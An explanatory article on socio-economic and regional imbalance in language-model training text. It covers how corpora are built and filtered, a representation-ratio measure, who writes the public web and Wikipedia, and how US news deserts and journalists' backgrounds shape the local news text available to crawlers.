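# Socio-economic and regional bias in the text that language models learn from

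## What it means for a community to be underrepresented in training text

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a *pretraining corpus*, a very large body of text that is mostly web pages but also includes books, academic papers, reference works and computer code. Some communities write far more of that text than others. Socio-economic and regional bias in training text is the resulting imbalance by place, income and education. It matters because a model's language, and most of its information about the world, come from the corpus.

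### How developers make a corpus

Developers measure corpora in *tokens*, the words and word fragments that models process. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, put the usual size at between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. Most corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of more than 300 billion web pages. Its crawler, a program that visits pages and saves copies, adds 3 to 5 billion pages a month. The crawler does not log in to sites, so the archive is missing a lot of social media. Nearly half of what the crawler collects is in English. The archive is also not a random sample of the web. It grew from a list of starting addresses that volunteers supplied in 2008, according to Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*.

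Developers often don't disclose what they do with crawled web pages before training a model on them. OpenAI's documentation for its August 2025 open-weight models gives little detail about the data beyond its size, "trillions of tokens", and its emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes much more, and *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on one of its model families, lets readers trace the pages from the crawl to the model.

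The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion web documents and stripped out the formatting code to leave readable text. It then used simple rules to discard spam, adult sites, very short or very long pages, and pages full of symbols or repetition. A small classifier predicted the language of each document, and the team kept only English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Two-thirds of these were exact copies of other documents. After the team removed exact copies and near-copies, 9.7 billion remained.

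The next step was the *quality filter*, a rule or classifier that decides which web documents enter a corpus. Developers often build one by training a classifier on examples of text they regard as good (the *reference corpus*) and examples of ordinary web text, then scoring every document by its similarity to the good examples. The reference corpus has often been Wikipedia and books, but the Olmo team mainly used explanations and chatbot conversations. The team sorted the documents on each of 24 topics into 20 quality bands, dropped low bands and repeated high ones. In the report's sample curve, the bottom 40% is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times.

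Last, the team decided how much of each source and topic to use. It trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them, and used the results to predict which mixture would score best. The final corpus, built from that mixture, has 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76% come from Common Crawl, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code. About one in eighty of the original web documents remained at the end.

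Any of these steps can raise or lower a community's share. Deduplication probably raises the share of a small-town blog that nobody reprinted, because it cuts a wire story that ran on 300 news sites down to one copy and leaves the blog intact. The mixing step moved Olmo's web text heavily towards science and software, which reduces the share of people who write mainly about the county council and high school football.

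The makeup of the training text affects a model's behaviour because training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the token that actually came next in the text more probable. A spelling or a fact that appears a million times can shift those numbers a million times, while one that appears twice has little effect. The Olmo experiments give direct evidence that composition matters. One-billion-parameter models trained on the chosen web mixture instead of the natural one performed better on average, and only 13 of 54 tasks got worse. Tuning the mixture for mathematics or for code produced different mixtures, each better at its own target. However, the team was moving text between topics, and tests that lean towards science, mathematics and code can't show whether moving text between communities has effects of a similar size. *Post-training*, the later training, often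 on human ratings, that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, can also mask or add to the effects of the corpus.

### The representation ratio

"Underrepresented" needs a number behind it. *UniMax* (2023), a paper on how to balance languages in training, supplies one for languages, and it extends easily to any group:

**representation ratio = (group's share of the tokens) ÷ (group's share of a comparison population)**

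A ratio of 1 means the group's share of the text matches its share of the people. A ratio below 1 means the group is underrepresented. *UniMax* calculated this ratio for languages in the training corpus of mT5, a multilingual model, by comparing each language's share of the text with its share of the world's native speakers. Languages in the corpus ranged from seven times underrepresented to more than 900 times overrepresented. The five with the lowest ratios were Chinese, Punjabi, Yoruba, Bengali and Hindi. Odia, which has 33 million native speakers in India, was not in the corpus, so its ratio was zero.

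Suppose a country has 100 million residents, 20 million of them in rural areas. The country's residents wrote every token in a corpus, and rural residents wrote 8% of the tokens. When the comparison population is all residents, the rural ratio is the rural share of the text divided by the rural share of the population, 8% ÷ 20%, or 0.4. Only the comparison population changes between the rows below.

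| Comparison population (all numbers invented) | Rural group's share of it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All residents | 20 of 100 million = 20% | 0.4 |
| All adults online | 9.6 of 60 million = 16% | 0.5 |
| All speakers of the language, worldwide | 20 of 400 million = 5% | 1.6 |

The same people are underrepresented in the first two rows and overrepresented in the third, because 300 million speakers in other countries wrote nothing in this corpus. All three figures are correct. The second row excludes children and people without a connection, so it comes closer to measuring what people do once they are online. Comparing it with the first row splits the shortfall into two factors. The first is 0.5, because rural adults who are online write less, and the second is 0.8, because rural people make up 16% of online adults but 20% of residents. Multiplying them gives the 0.4 in the first row. If the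 second factor accounted for most of the shortfall, broadband and demography would explain more of it than writing habits.

In real data, too, whether a country is underrepresented depends on the population it is compared with. In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) worked out where people lived whose posts appear in hate speech datasets, which are collections of labelled posts used to train detection software. For English, the countries' shares of posts had a correlation of 0.99 with their shares of Twitter users. Compared with Facebook and Instagram users, or with all English speakers, the United States and Britain were far overrepresented, and India, Nigeria and Pakistan were underrepresented. Even in the Twitter comparison, some countries' shares were well off, which is possible despite such a high correlation. The team could locate the writers of only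 8% of the English posts.

A ratio also captures only one sense of "representative". Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace other senses, including typicality, coverage and inclusion, and point out that no sample can match a population on every variable at once. A corpus could match the country by region and still be far from matching it by income within each region. A group with a higher ratio can also have less coverage. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, the invented rural group would have 80 billion tokens at a ratio of 0.4, while a group making up 0.1% of the population would have one billion at a perfect ratio of 1. The smaller group may be worse off if the concern is whether a model has enough text to learn from.

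### Author, subject and audience

A text has people who wrote it, people it is about and people it is for, and a community can be present in one role and missing from another. Wikipedia's coverage of rural America is the clearest case. Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Not at Home on the Range*, found that editors who specialize in the local area wrote, on average, less than 5% of the content of articles about very rural US places. For urban places the figure was over 37%. Bots and bulk-editing tools produced more than 23% of the rural content, against 4.5% of the urban, and much of this kind of text is census figures poured into a template. So a remote county may have its article, and a model trained on Wikipedia will "know" its population, without anyone there having written a word. (An editor's local focus is a stand-in for living there, so these percentages are only a guide to how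 much residents wrote.)

The split looks similar between countries. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) catalogued more than 13,000 records of datasets that researchers built for language technology, and separated the country each dataset represents from the country whose institutions produced it. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough records to compare, most of the datasets about the country came from outside it. These are research datasets rather than pretraining corpora, and only 18% of the records explicitly tied the data to a country.

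Individual documents can be hard to classify. When a metropolitan reporter writes for a national paper about a farming town's closing hospital, the subject is rural, but the author and most of the audience are not. If the reporter quotes a farmer at length, the article includes a few sentences of the farmer's speech, chosen and probably tidied by someone else. A blog on farm loans by a banker in the same town has a rural author and raises the rural ratio, but it does not add to the representation of the town's poorer residents and may not contain any local dialect. A state agency's page on food assistance is written by civil servants for poor households. A student who grew up in the town and now posts from a university in the city may use the town's vocabulary from a city internet address.

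Whether to count authors or subjects depends on what one wants to explain. How well a model handles the way people write should depend mostly on how much of the text they wrote. What it knows about a place should depend on how much text is about that place, whoever wrote it, although outsiders may get things wrong or leave them out. *Dataset Geography* (2021) looks at subjects by counting the places that a dataset mentions. In one Swahili dataset, only about 17% of the mentions were of the main Swahili-speaking countries. That is a useful warning about the dataset's content, but it doesn't show who wrote the sentences.

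### Region, rurality, income, education and dialect

People often run these together as if "rural", "poor" and "Southern" were one condition. They overlap, but each needs its own measurement.

*Region* means geographic location, and every large region has cities and countryside, rich districts and poor ones. *Socioeconomic status* (SES) is the position of a person or area by income, education and occupation. These measures don't always match. A retired plumber, for example, may have more money but less schooling than a newly qualified librarian. Documents almost never state an author's income, so researchers usually rely on area figures, such as a ZIP code's median income, which describe the author's neighbours as much as the author.

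The United States has more than one official definition of *rural*. The U.S. Census Bureau counts everything outside an urban area as rural. Under the current criteria, as the USDA Economic Research Service (the Department of Agriculture's research agency) summarizes them, an urban area needs at least 2,000 housing units or 5,000 residents. Under the 2010 criteria, 2,500 residents were enough, so a town of 3,000 people and 1,200 homes that was urban then is rural now. Many researchers instead use "nonmetro" counties, which lie outside metropolitan labour markets. According to the research service's *Defining rural areas*, there are 1,958 of these counties, with 14% of the population and 72% of the land, and they include towns of up to 49,999 people. In 2000, 21% of Americans were rural by the Census Bureau's definition and 17% were nonmetro, and the two groups had different socioeconomic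 profiles, according to *Defining the "Rural" in Rural America*. Two studies of the same corpus could therefore correctly report different ratios for "rural America".

*Dialect* is a property of the language, and it is a poor guide to the other four. Many people who speak a regional or working-class variety write standard English for strangers, so counting dialect features will miss them. It will also pick up novelists and comedians who imitate the variety. A language label is an even poorer guide to place. In *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (2020), which matched text to countries, English made up 30% of the web data and 37% of the social media data.

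### The argument for changing the text

Worries about underrepresentation usually rest on a single argument with five premises, though few people state it in full. The argument would fail if evidence showed any one of the premises to be false.

1. **Some communities write less of the public text than their numbers would suggest.** A representation ratio near 1 would count against this. So would a discovery that the documents nobody can place come mostly from the communities that appear to be absent, which is a live possibility, since location data are rarely missing at random. Private writing is beside the point here. A county whose residents post all day in closed Facebook groups still contributes little that a crawler can reach.

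2. **Selection removes more of what they write.** The test is to compare the ratio before and after filtering. If a filter keeps a tenth of everybody's tokens, the invented rural group stays at 0.4. If it keeps a tenth of other people's tokens and a twentieth of theirs, their share falls from 8% to about 4%, and the ratio to about 0.2. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, found such a tilt in the scores that one filter gave to school newspapers. Equal survival rates would refute the premise. If the rates became equal only after comparing sports reports with sports reports and editorials with editorials, the community would still lose text, but because of its topics and not its way of writing.

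3. **Models therefore handle their language and their places worse.** There are two claims here, that a gap exists and that missing text causes it. Equal accuracy on comparable tasks would dispose of the first. For the second, the cleanest experiment would train two models that differ only in how much of the community's text they get. If the extra text changed nothing, the cause would have to be elsewhere, perhaps in post-training. That stage has skews of its own: among the volunteers who wrote and rated one public post-training dataset, Ziems and colleagues report, 89% were men and the median age was 26.

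4. **This harms them.** Ziems and colleagues distinguish a service that works less well for some users, output that stereotypes or erases a group, and an unequal distribution of opportunities and resources such as wages. A gap on a laboratory test need not lead to any of these. People may rephrase the question and get the same help, or the errors may fall on questions that nobody in the community asks. Trials in which its members got advice and decisions as good as everyone else's would be strong evidence against harm.

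5. **So developers should change the text.** This is the only premise with a "should" in it, and it doesn't follow from the other four. It also needs changing the corpus to work, and to work better than the alternatives, such as different post-training or retrieval, in which a system looks up documents at the moment someone asks a question. If retrieval closed the gap at a fraction of the cost, the case for rebuilding the corpus would be weak even with everything before it established. It would be weaker still if the communities themselves objected to the collection of more of their writing, which developers have mostly gathered so far without asking.

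## Who writes the public web

In the early 2000s, poor and rural people were underrepresented in public text largely because fewer of them had an internet connection. In the United States, that no longer explains much of the gap, because almost every adult is online, including most poor and rural adults. Anyone online could in principle publish a page that a crawler saves, but far fewer people do. The first premise therefore depends mainly on who writes in public and on how much other people write in places a crawler can't reach.

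### Getting online

In the invented rural example, a group's representation ratio had two factors, one for access to the internet and one for how much people write once they are online. Among adults, the access factor is the group's rate of internet use divided by the rate for all adults. The table gives this factor for several American groups, calculated from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026), which is based on a survey of 5,511 adults between January and June.

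| US adults, 2026 | Use the internet | Home broadband | Smartphone but no home broadband | Access factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household income under $30,000 | 91% | 57% | 29% | 0.94 |
| Household income $100,000 or more | 99% | 92% | 7% | 1.02 |
| High school education or less | 93% | 65% | 23% | 0.96 |
| College graduates | 99% | 89% | 9% | 1.02 |
| Rural | 95% | 72% | 20% | 0.98 |
| Suburban | 97% | 84% | 11% | 1.00 |
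| Urban | 97% | 75% | 20% | 1.00 |
| Everyone | 97% | 78% | 16% | 1.00 |

If low-income adults who are online wrote as much public text as everyone else online, their representation ratio would be 0.94. If the measured ratio were 0.4, lack of access would account for very little of the shortfall, and differences in what people do online would account for the rest (a factor of about 0.43). Access matters even less for rural adults. Their two-point gap in access is about the size of the survey's overall margin of error, 1.8 points, and the margin for a subgroup is wider.

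The kind of connection people have still varies a lot, but much more by income than between rural and urban areas. Rural and urban adults are equally likely to rely on a smartphone, while adults in the poorest households are four times as likely to do so as those in the richest. This probably affects what people write, because writing a long blog post or fixing a Wikipedia citation is tedious on a phone, which is much better suited to short messages.

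Web pages outlive the conditions in which people wrote them. In 2008, when Common Crawl's archive began, 54% of adults in households earning under $30,000 were online, against 95% of those in households earning $75,000 or more. The access factor was 0.73 for the poorer group, 0.85 for rural adults, and 0.51 for people who hadn't finished high school. Pew surveyed people by phone then and now also uses the web and mail, so the comparison over time is rough. A corpus with many old pages would still reflect an access gap that has since mostly closed.

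### From reading to publishing

Researchers have studied who creates online content for more than twenty years, and the answer depends heavily on what they count. Pew Research Center's *Content Creation Online* reported that 44% of adult internet users surveyed in 2003, representing more than 53 million people, had created something online. But that figure included posting photos and sharing files, which add little text for a language model to learn from.

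The best-known study of class differences, sociologist Jen Schradie's *The digital production gap* (2011), used surveys of American adults to examine ten activities, from running a website or blog to posting in discussion forums and on social media. It used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, such as ever having blogged, vary with education and other characteristics. People of higher class were more likely to produce content, and the gap remained among people already online. Schradie attributes much of it to control over digital tools and to internet habits that come with an elite background. Roughly, someone with their own computer, time to use it and a job that involves writing is better placed to start a blog than someone who uses a library computer.

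A follow-up by Schradie drew on 13 national surveys from 2002 to 2008. According to *Democracy and Digital Inequality*, a project page from CITRIS, a University of California research centre, the education gap in blogging persisted over those years, again even among people online. The pattern in the 2011 study could have come from pooling many surveys with different questions, but a separate test of a single survey that covered many of the activities also showed inequality.

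British evidence from 2010 is more mixed. In a national random sample, elite status made no difference to whether people created "skilled" content, and people outside the elite were more likely to create social and entertainment content. Only political content came disproportionately from elites. The results may differ from other findings partly because the studies define content differently. The British analysis counted having a social network profile as creating content, even though a profile can contain almost no text. The studies also differed in their populations, respondents' ages and dates.

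Even if the British pattern held generally, a crawl would not necessarily be balanced. People tend to post social and entertainment content on platforms that require a login, whereas political commentary is often on open sites, since its writers want strangers to find it. A crawler would then collect a lot of political commentary, the elite-heavy category, and much less social and entertainment content.

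The surveys have three limitations as evidence about training text. First, they are old. The American ones ended in 2008, before most people had smartphones, and many people who might have blogged then would now post on a social network or make videos. Second, they count people, while corpora are measured in tokens. If 10% of graduates and 5% of non-graduates have blogs, graduates could write twice as many words per person, or ten times as many if their blogs have more frequent and longer posts. Third, the surveys cover only what individuals write for themselves. Companies, universities and government agencies pay people to write many web pages, and those people are probably better educated than average, so the surveys may understate the education gap in the text as a whole.

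Social media doesn't remove the imbalance among people who post. *Potential Biases in Big Data* (Hargittai, 2018) found that, in a national sample of American adults, people of higher socioeconomic status were more likely to be on several of the major platforms, so researchers who study public opinion through posts hear more from the better off. The sociologist Grant Blank reached a similar view of Twitter, and agreed in an interview with the Oxford Internet Institute that the site's bias could make it useful for studying elites. According to the institute's summary of the research, collecting more data can't correct a biased sample. The same applies to a crawl, since collecting ten times as many pages from the same web would not change a poorly represented group's share of the text.

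### Wikipedia

Wikipedia influences language models out of proportion to its size, because developers have often trained them on all of it and also used it as a reference corpus when filtering other text. In *The Pipeline of Online Participation Inequalities*, Shaw and Hargittai (2018) treat editing Wikipedia as the last of a series of steps. A person must first have heard of the site, visited it and learned that anyone can edit it, and people drop out at every step. The Signpost (2018), Wikipedia's community newspaper, describes the data as a survey of about 1,500 US adults with a question for each step.

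Education and internet skills are important factors in who becomes a contributor. This fits Schradie's results and helps explain why near-universal access hasn't produced near-universal authorship. Someone can read Wikipedia every day and never write for it because they don't know they can edit it. Teaching people that they can might bring in some new editors, but it wouldn't give them more free time, or the confidence to argue with strangers about sources.

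The urban bias is easier to measure, because articles about places have coordinates. Johnson and colleagues found that rural content was of systematically lower quality and that much less of it came from locally focused editors. Some of the quality gap would remain even with plenty of rural editors, because Wikipedia articles are expected to cite published sources, and a county with no newspaper or historian has few. Gururangan and colleagues, drawing on 2020 work by Michael Mandiberg, also say that editors are less likely to come from rural areas and that coverage of those areas is thinner. They add that a fairly small number of people write most of the encyclopedia. The survey figures on who has *ever* edited are therefore a weak guide to who wrote most of the text, since a few thousand prolific editors could have quite different backgrounds from the many people who have made only a minor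 correction.

In one check, the ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia were seven US presidents, two major figures in Christianity and the British queen. The list covers the people written about, so it doesn't show where the editors live, but a geographically even set of English speakers seems unlikely to have produced it.

### Reddit's links and OpenWebText

OpenAI wanted to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, on web pages that someone had found worth reading. It collected the pages behind links that had received at least three upvotes on Reddit, a discussion site where users submit links and vote on them. OpenAI didn't release the resulting dataset, WebText, so researchers study an open imitation called OpenWebText.

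Reddit's users therefore chose, in effect, what went into the corpus, though they wrote hardly any of it. According to figures that Gururangan and colleagues cite, 71% of Reddit's users in 2016 were male, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% called themselves liberal while 19% called themselves conservative. These figures are more relevant to a 2019 model than today's would be. They show that the people choosing the text were unusual, but they don't cover income or rurality, so they don't show whether those people were rich or urban.

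OpenWebText contains pages from 311,000 web domains, but Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the domains supplied 75% of the documents. Their counts for individual sites imply a total of about 7.6 million documents, so the largest 3,100 or so domains average about 1,800 documents each, and the other 308,000 average about six. The ten largest are mostly British, American and Canadian news sites, led by the BBC and the Guardian, and together they supplied more than a tenth of all the documents.

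These numbers don't show how many people wrote the documents, because one domain can host many authors. Blogspot and Tumblr are also among the most common domains, and each hosts an enormous number of amateur writers. A corpus that gets three-quarters of its documents from 1% of domains could still have a broad set of contributors if most of those domains were blogging platforms. This seems unlikely in OpenWebText because news sites are so prominent, but the 75% figure alone doesn't rule it out.

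Selection by popularity also adds to any inequality in who gets read. Schradie and Bekirsky (2020), in *The Digital Production Gap in the Algorithmic Era*, argue that platforms' control over distribution has made it even harder for ordinary people to be heard than it was on the early web. If a retired machinist writes a good history of the local mill and no one shares it, the page won't get the three Reddit upvotes it needs to enter OpenWebText. A general crawl such as Common Crawl has a better chance of finding the page because it has no voting rule, so OpenWebText's skew doesn't carry over directly to the newer corpora built from Common Crawl.

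Books are the other traditional source. BERT, an influential Google model from 2018, learned partly from 7,185 self-published novels. Self-publishing doesn't require an agent or a contract, so it may be more open to writers without money or connections, but the novels come with no information about their authors' incomes. Books3, a larger collection, contains hundreds of thousands of pirated e-books. Gururangan and colleagues found that American and British writers of romance, mystery and children's fiction were the most common in it.

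### What a crawler cannot reach

A crawler misses much of social media and everything people write in messaging apps. It also misses speech, which is most of the language that most people produce. Poorer people may therefore write little, or they may write a lot in places a crawler doesn't reach, and the surveys of blogging can't show which.

A hypothetical example shows how much it could matter whether people write on public pages. Suppose American adults in the poorest and richest households write the same number of words once they are online, but the poorer group puts 5% of its words on public pages and the richer group 10%. In Pew's figures, 91% of the poorer group and 99% of the richer group are online, so the poorer group would supply (0.91 / 0.99) × 0.5, or 0.46 times as much public text per person. Almost all of that shortfall would come from the smaller share of words the poorer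 group puts on public pages.

Some evidence suggests that class affects where people write. In British surveys between 2012 and 2015, people in the two lowest social grades, which include unskilled workers and people on state benefits, were less likely to use the internet. Those who did use it were more likely than users from other classes to concentrate on social media. If American habits are similar, a web crawl would miss a larger share of what low-income people write than of what professionals write.

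A good deal of the missing text probably exists but is out of reach. How much is unclear, because measuring it would require a count of private and semi-private writing by income, which hardly anyone outside the platforms could make. The education gap in blogging among people who were already online also suggests that some of the missing text was never written, at least in the case of long public prose, the kind of text developers have tended to want.

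Developers can find neglected public pages by crawling the web better, but they can't collect pages that nobody wrote. A company that owns a social network may be able to use posts that Common Crawl doesn't collect, so the same community could be better represented in one company's corpus than in another's. Private messages raise a separate privacy concern, because the people who wrote them expected only their friends to read them.

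### Other countries and people who do not write

Access still explains a lot of the difference between countries. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 76% of the world's people use the internet, with 93% online in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. The access factor for low-income countries is therefore 0.42, a far bigger effect than any in the American table. For rural residents worldwide, 63% of whom are online, the factor is 0.83. The average mobile broadband subscription in a high-income country also carries about six times as much data a month as one in a low-income country.

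A region's share of the data can be even lower than its internet access would predict. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, cite a 2024 audit of text, speech and video datasets by Longpre and colleagues, which found that less than 0.2% of the data, on average, originated in South America. The continent has about 5% of the world's people, so its representation ratio would be below 0.04. The audit also found little sign of improvement in recent years. However, a dataset may not originate where its authors live, as the *AtlasNLP* catalogue showed. For example, a dataset that an American laboratory compiled from Brazilian web pages could count as American.

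The imbalance looks milder when measured by language. Portuguese accounts for about 2% of the pages in a typical Common Crawl snapshot, and perhaps 3% of the world's people speak it. But the share varies widely between snapshots. In the three that Almeida and colleagues used, it was 2.2% and 2.1% in 2021, then 1.15% in 2022. The crawler probably visited a different mix of sites, since Brazilians are unlikely to have halved their output in a year. A community's share of a corpus can therefore change a lot without any change in how much its members write.

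No crawl can include people who do not write. Hirmer, Leonard and colleagues (2021), in *Building Representative Corpora from Illiterate Communities*, point out that the usual ways of collecting language data, such as scraping websites or social media, assume both literacy and an internet connection. Researchers who collect local newspapers or interview staff at international organizations get text about poor villages, mostly from people who don't live in them. African countries with more rural populations tend to have lower literacy and fewer internet users, so the same people are likely to be missing for several reasons, and giving them an internet connection would remove only one.

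Hirmer and colleagues propose using spoken interviews instead, transcribed word for word. This is slow work in places where the roads may be passable for only part of the year, and it can reproduce the imbalance on a smaller scale. An interviewer may speak only to men because of local custom, or reach only wealthier households because the survey is by mobile phone. Transcribers can also misunderstand neighbouring language varieties. In Toro and Bunyoro, two adjoining parts of Uganda, the word *omunyoro* means "husband" in one and a member of the local tribe in the other.

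What people say also depends on who is asking and why. Villagers who know that an organization wants to build a school have a reason to talk about how much they value education, and those who just had a bad harvest will talk about farming even if the clinic worries them as much. Hirmer and colleagues note that most existing data of this kind comes from development projects. A corpus of interviews for a rural electrification scheme would contain the villagers' own words, but a disproportionate number of them would be about electricity.

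## Who writes the news and which places it covers

People who publish nothing online can still appear in public text through local news. A county weekly may quote a retired farmer who has never written a web page, and its report of a school board meeting may be the only account a crawler can find. The first premise, that some communities write less of the public text than their share of the population would suggest, therefore depends partly on where newspapers survive and who works for them.

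### News in known corpora

The older corpora that outsiders have examined contain a moderate amount of news, and much of it comes from very large outlets. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) ranked the websites in C4, a corpus Google made from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and the Guardian were all in the top ten by number of tokens. The Washington Post's 2023 analysis of C4 put news and media at about 13% of the content it could classify.

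Researchers can count pages from particular outlets in newer corpora by matching web addresses against a list. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) used this method to build a dataset of 118 million articles by state-controlled media from FineWeb, an English corpus of more than 15 trillion tokens, and its multilingual companion. Researchers with a good list of American weeklies could count their pages in the same way.

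Good lists of news outlets are hard to get. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) took British news sites from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and compared them with the directories of the Public Interest News Foundation. The Wikidata list covered 54% of the corporate-owned outlets in the directories, 9% of the independent ones and 3.7% of the community radio stations. A count of the outlets in a corpus based on that list would miss most small outlets, even if the corpus contained plenty of their text.

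Common Crawl's separate crawl of news sites, CC-News, has the same problem. *Infini-News* (2026) indexed 1.357 billion of its articles, from 103,052 domains, and could assign a country to 58% of the domains. Those domains average about 18,900 articles each, while the ones with no known country average about 5,200. The unplaced sites mostly have generic addresses such as .com, no Wikidata entry and no usable contact details. Small American newspapers seem to fit this description, so the unplaced sites may well include many rural outlets.

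A long list of sources can also give a false impression of variety. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (2026) compared six months of CC-News, about 104 million articles, with a similar number from GDELT, a project that monitors news around the world. It reports that outlets with ten or fewer articles make up 28% of CC-News. This must be a share of domains, because the paper's other figures imply about 27,000 domains, and 28% of them with ten articles each would supply less than 0.1% of the articles. Only 17% of the CC-News domains are also in GDELT, so an outlet's absence from one collection is weak evidence that crawlers can't reach it.

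### News deserts

Researchers at Northwestern University's Medill School keep a database of American local news outlets. They call a county with no professional, locally based source of news a *news desert*. The Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) reports 238 news deserts, up 26 in a year. *Local TV's chokehold makes newspapers look competitive* (Fischer, 2026) reports that 170 newspapers closed or merged, up from 148 in the previous year's report. The ten largest newspaper companies accounted for less than a tenth of the closures, and small independent owners for about a third.

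In *The State of Local News 2025*, Metzger (2025) counted 212 news deserts among the country's 3,144 counties, and another 1,525 counties with a single news source, usually a weekly paper. Almost 50 million people lived in these two groups of counties. The "watch list" in the table consists of 249 counties that have one source left and, according to the researchers' model, a more than 40% chance of losing it within ten years.

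| 2025 | News deserts | Watch-list counties | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median household income | $61,595 | $54,135 | $77,719 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 20.5% | 19.4% | 36.2% |
| Below the poverty line | 16.4% | 18.3% | 12.5% |
| Median age | 43.5 | 45.2 | 39.2 |

The watch-list counties, which the model predicts will be the next to lose their news, are poorer than the counties that are already news deserts. Almost 80% of the news deserts are rural. These county-level figures can't show whether a newspaper in a richer county writes much about the county's poorer residents.

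Most rural counties are not news deserts. If all the rural news deserts are nonmetro counties, about 170 of the country's 1,958 nonmetro counties (9%) had no source of news in 2025, compared with about 4% of metro counties.

The shortage of local news looks much larger and less rural when measured by the number of journalists instead of outlets. *The Crisis*, a page from the advocacy group Rebuild Local News, reports that 209 million people live in communities where essential local reporting "has all but disappeared". Fewer than 50 million Americans live in nonmetro counties, so at least three-quarters of those 209 million must live in metropolitan areas. Metzger also found that newspaper losses were especially pronounced in the suburbs of large cities, where hundreds of papers have merged. A suburb of 60,000 people may therefore appear in recent news text almost as rarely as a remote county,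 although its residents are more likely to write about it themselves.

### What happens to the text when a paper closes

When a local newspaper closes, its reporting on matters such as the county budget stops. Thirty newspapers closed in Illinois between July 2025 and August 2026, according to the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). The closures left a 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois, across five counties, with essentially no local journalism. The nearest regional daily, the Southern Illinoisan, has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Molly Parker, who used to work there, said of the more remote counties that "no one's getting there routinely."

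The topics covered in such a place probably change too. An editor with three reporters can justify sending one on a long drive to cover a murder or a flood, but not a zoning meeting. A national newspaper has even less reason to send anyone. The remaining text about the county could then be mostly about disasters and elections, with little about ordinary life there for a model to learn from.

When a newspaper closes, its old articles can also disappear from the web. If the owner stops paying for the website, later crawls can't collect them, though earlier snapshots may still have copies. FineWeb's English text comes from crawls going back to 2013, so it could include articles from a weekly that shut in 2018. A corpus made only from last year's crawls could include them only if someone else had kept the archive online.

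New outlets have mostly opened outside the news deserts. The Local News Initiative counts about 300 in the past five years, most of them digital, but in Metzger's data more than 90% of digital-only local news sites were in metro counties. The counties with digital sites were also richer and better educated than the news deserts.

Some sites that look local contain little or no local reporting. Patch ran more than 11,000 community news sites in 2025, and Metzger's team found original local reporting on 535 of them. Almost all the others were newsletters compiled from other sources. A crawler would find a page with the town's name on it, but deduplication might then delete most of the text because it also appears elsewhere.

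Shared reporting has a milder version of this problem. In October 2026 the Illinois Press Foundation launched Southern Illinois Source, which plans to use students and freelancers to cover the region's news deserts and share their stories with outlets across the state. This would add reporting about places that had none, but a deduplicated corpus will keep only one copy of each shared story.

### The local text that remains

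Despite the closures, rural America has more news outlets per person than the cities do. Metzger's database has 8,000 local outlets, 65% of them in urban or suburban areas. That leaves 35% for rural areas, and nonmetro counties have only 14% of the population. If every outlet published the same amount of text, the rural representation ratio for local news would be 35% ÷ 14%, or 2.5. (The two sources may not draw the rural boundary in exactly the same place.)

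Outlets don't all publish the same amount, but the average rural outlet would need to put online only about 30% as much text as the average urban one for the ratio to reach 1. A weekly with two employees could easily publish less than that compared with a metropolitan daily, but not compared with a suburban weekly of its own size. So rural places may well not be underrepresented in local news text, at least before developers filter it. National news would lower the ratio, since most of it is about other places.

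Radio adds less text than its reach suggests. Public broadcasters' signals reach 82% of news-desert counties, according to Metzger. What Works' *Digital startups are a bright spot* (2025) gives a figure of 46% for primary stations, which excludes repeaters that only relay another station's signal. A county can receive a station's signal without the station sending a reporter there or posting a written story about it. Metzger has said that public radio's reporting network needs to grow to match its distribution network, but in July 2025 Congress cancelled more than $1 billion in public broadcasting funds.

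Digitised historical newspapers are a better source of rural text. Chronicling America, the Library of Congress's free online collection, has millions of scanned pages, including many from small towns that no longer have a paper. A model could learn a good deal from them about how people in those towns lived and wrote a century ago, but not current facts such as the name of the local clinic. Scanning errors can also cause a quality filter to misclassify an old page as junk.

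### Who the journalists are

Even where a rural paper survives, the person writing it probably has more education than most people in the county. *The American Journalist in the Digital Age* (Willnat and Weaver, 2014) reported that 92% of the US journalists surveyed in 2013 were college graduates. In the average news desert, about 20% of adults have a degree, and the average for rural counties that still have a paper is unlikely to be close to 92%.

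*Elitist Britain 2019*, by the Sutton Trust and the Social Mobility Commission, found that 44% of British newspaper columnists had attended private schools, compared with 7% of the population. The figure for all journalists is probably lower, because columnists are a prominent minority of the profession. But columnists write opinion under their own names, so their class backgrounds are more likely to affect the text than those of journalists who compile football results.

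Adding more local news to a corpus would therefore add rural authors and many rural subjects, but few authors without degrees. People without degrees would appear mostly in quotations, readers' letters and notices that families write themselves.

### Paywalls, blocking and licences

A developer may not be able to collect news even when it is online. A crawler that doesn't log in may get only the headline and opening lines of an article behind a paywall. Publishers can also use a file called robots.txt to ask specific crawlers to stay away. A crawler's operator can ignore the request, and the file doesn't delete copies collected earlier.

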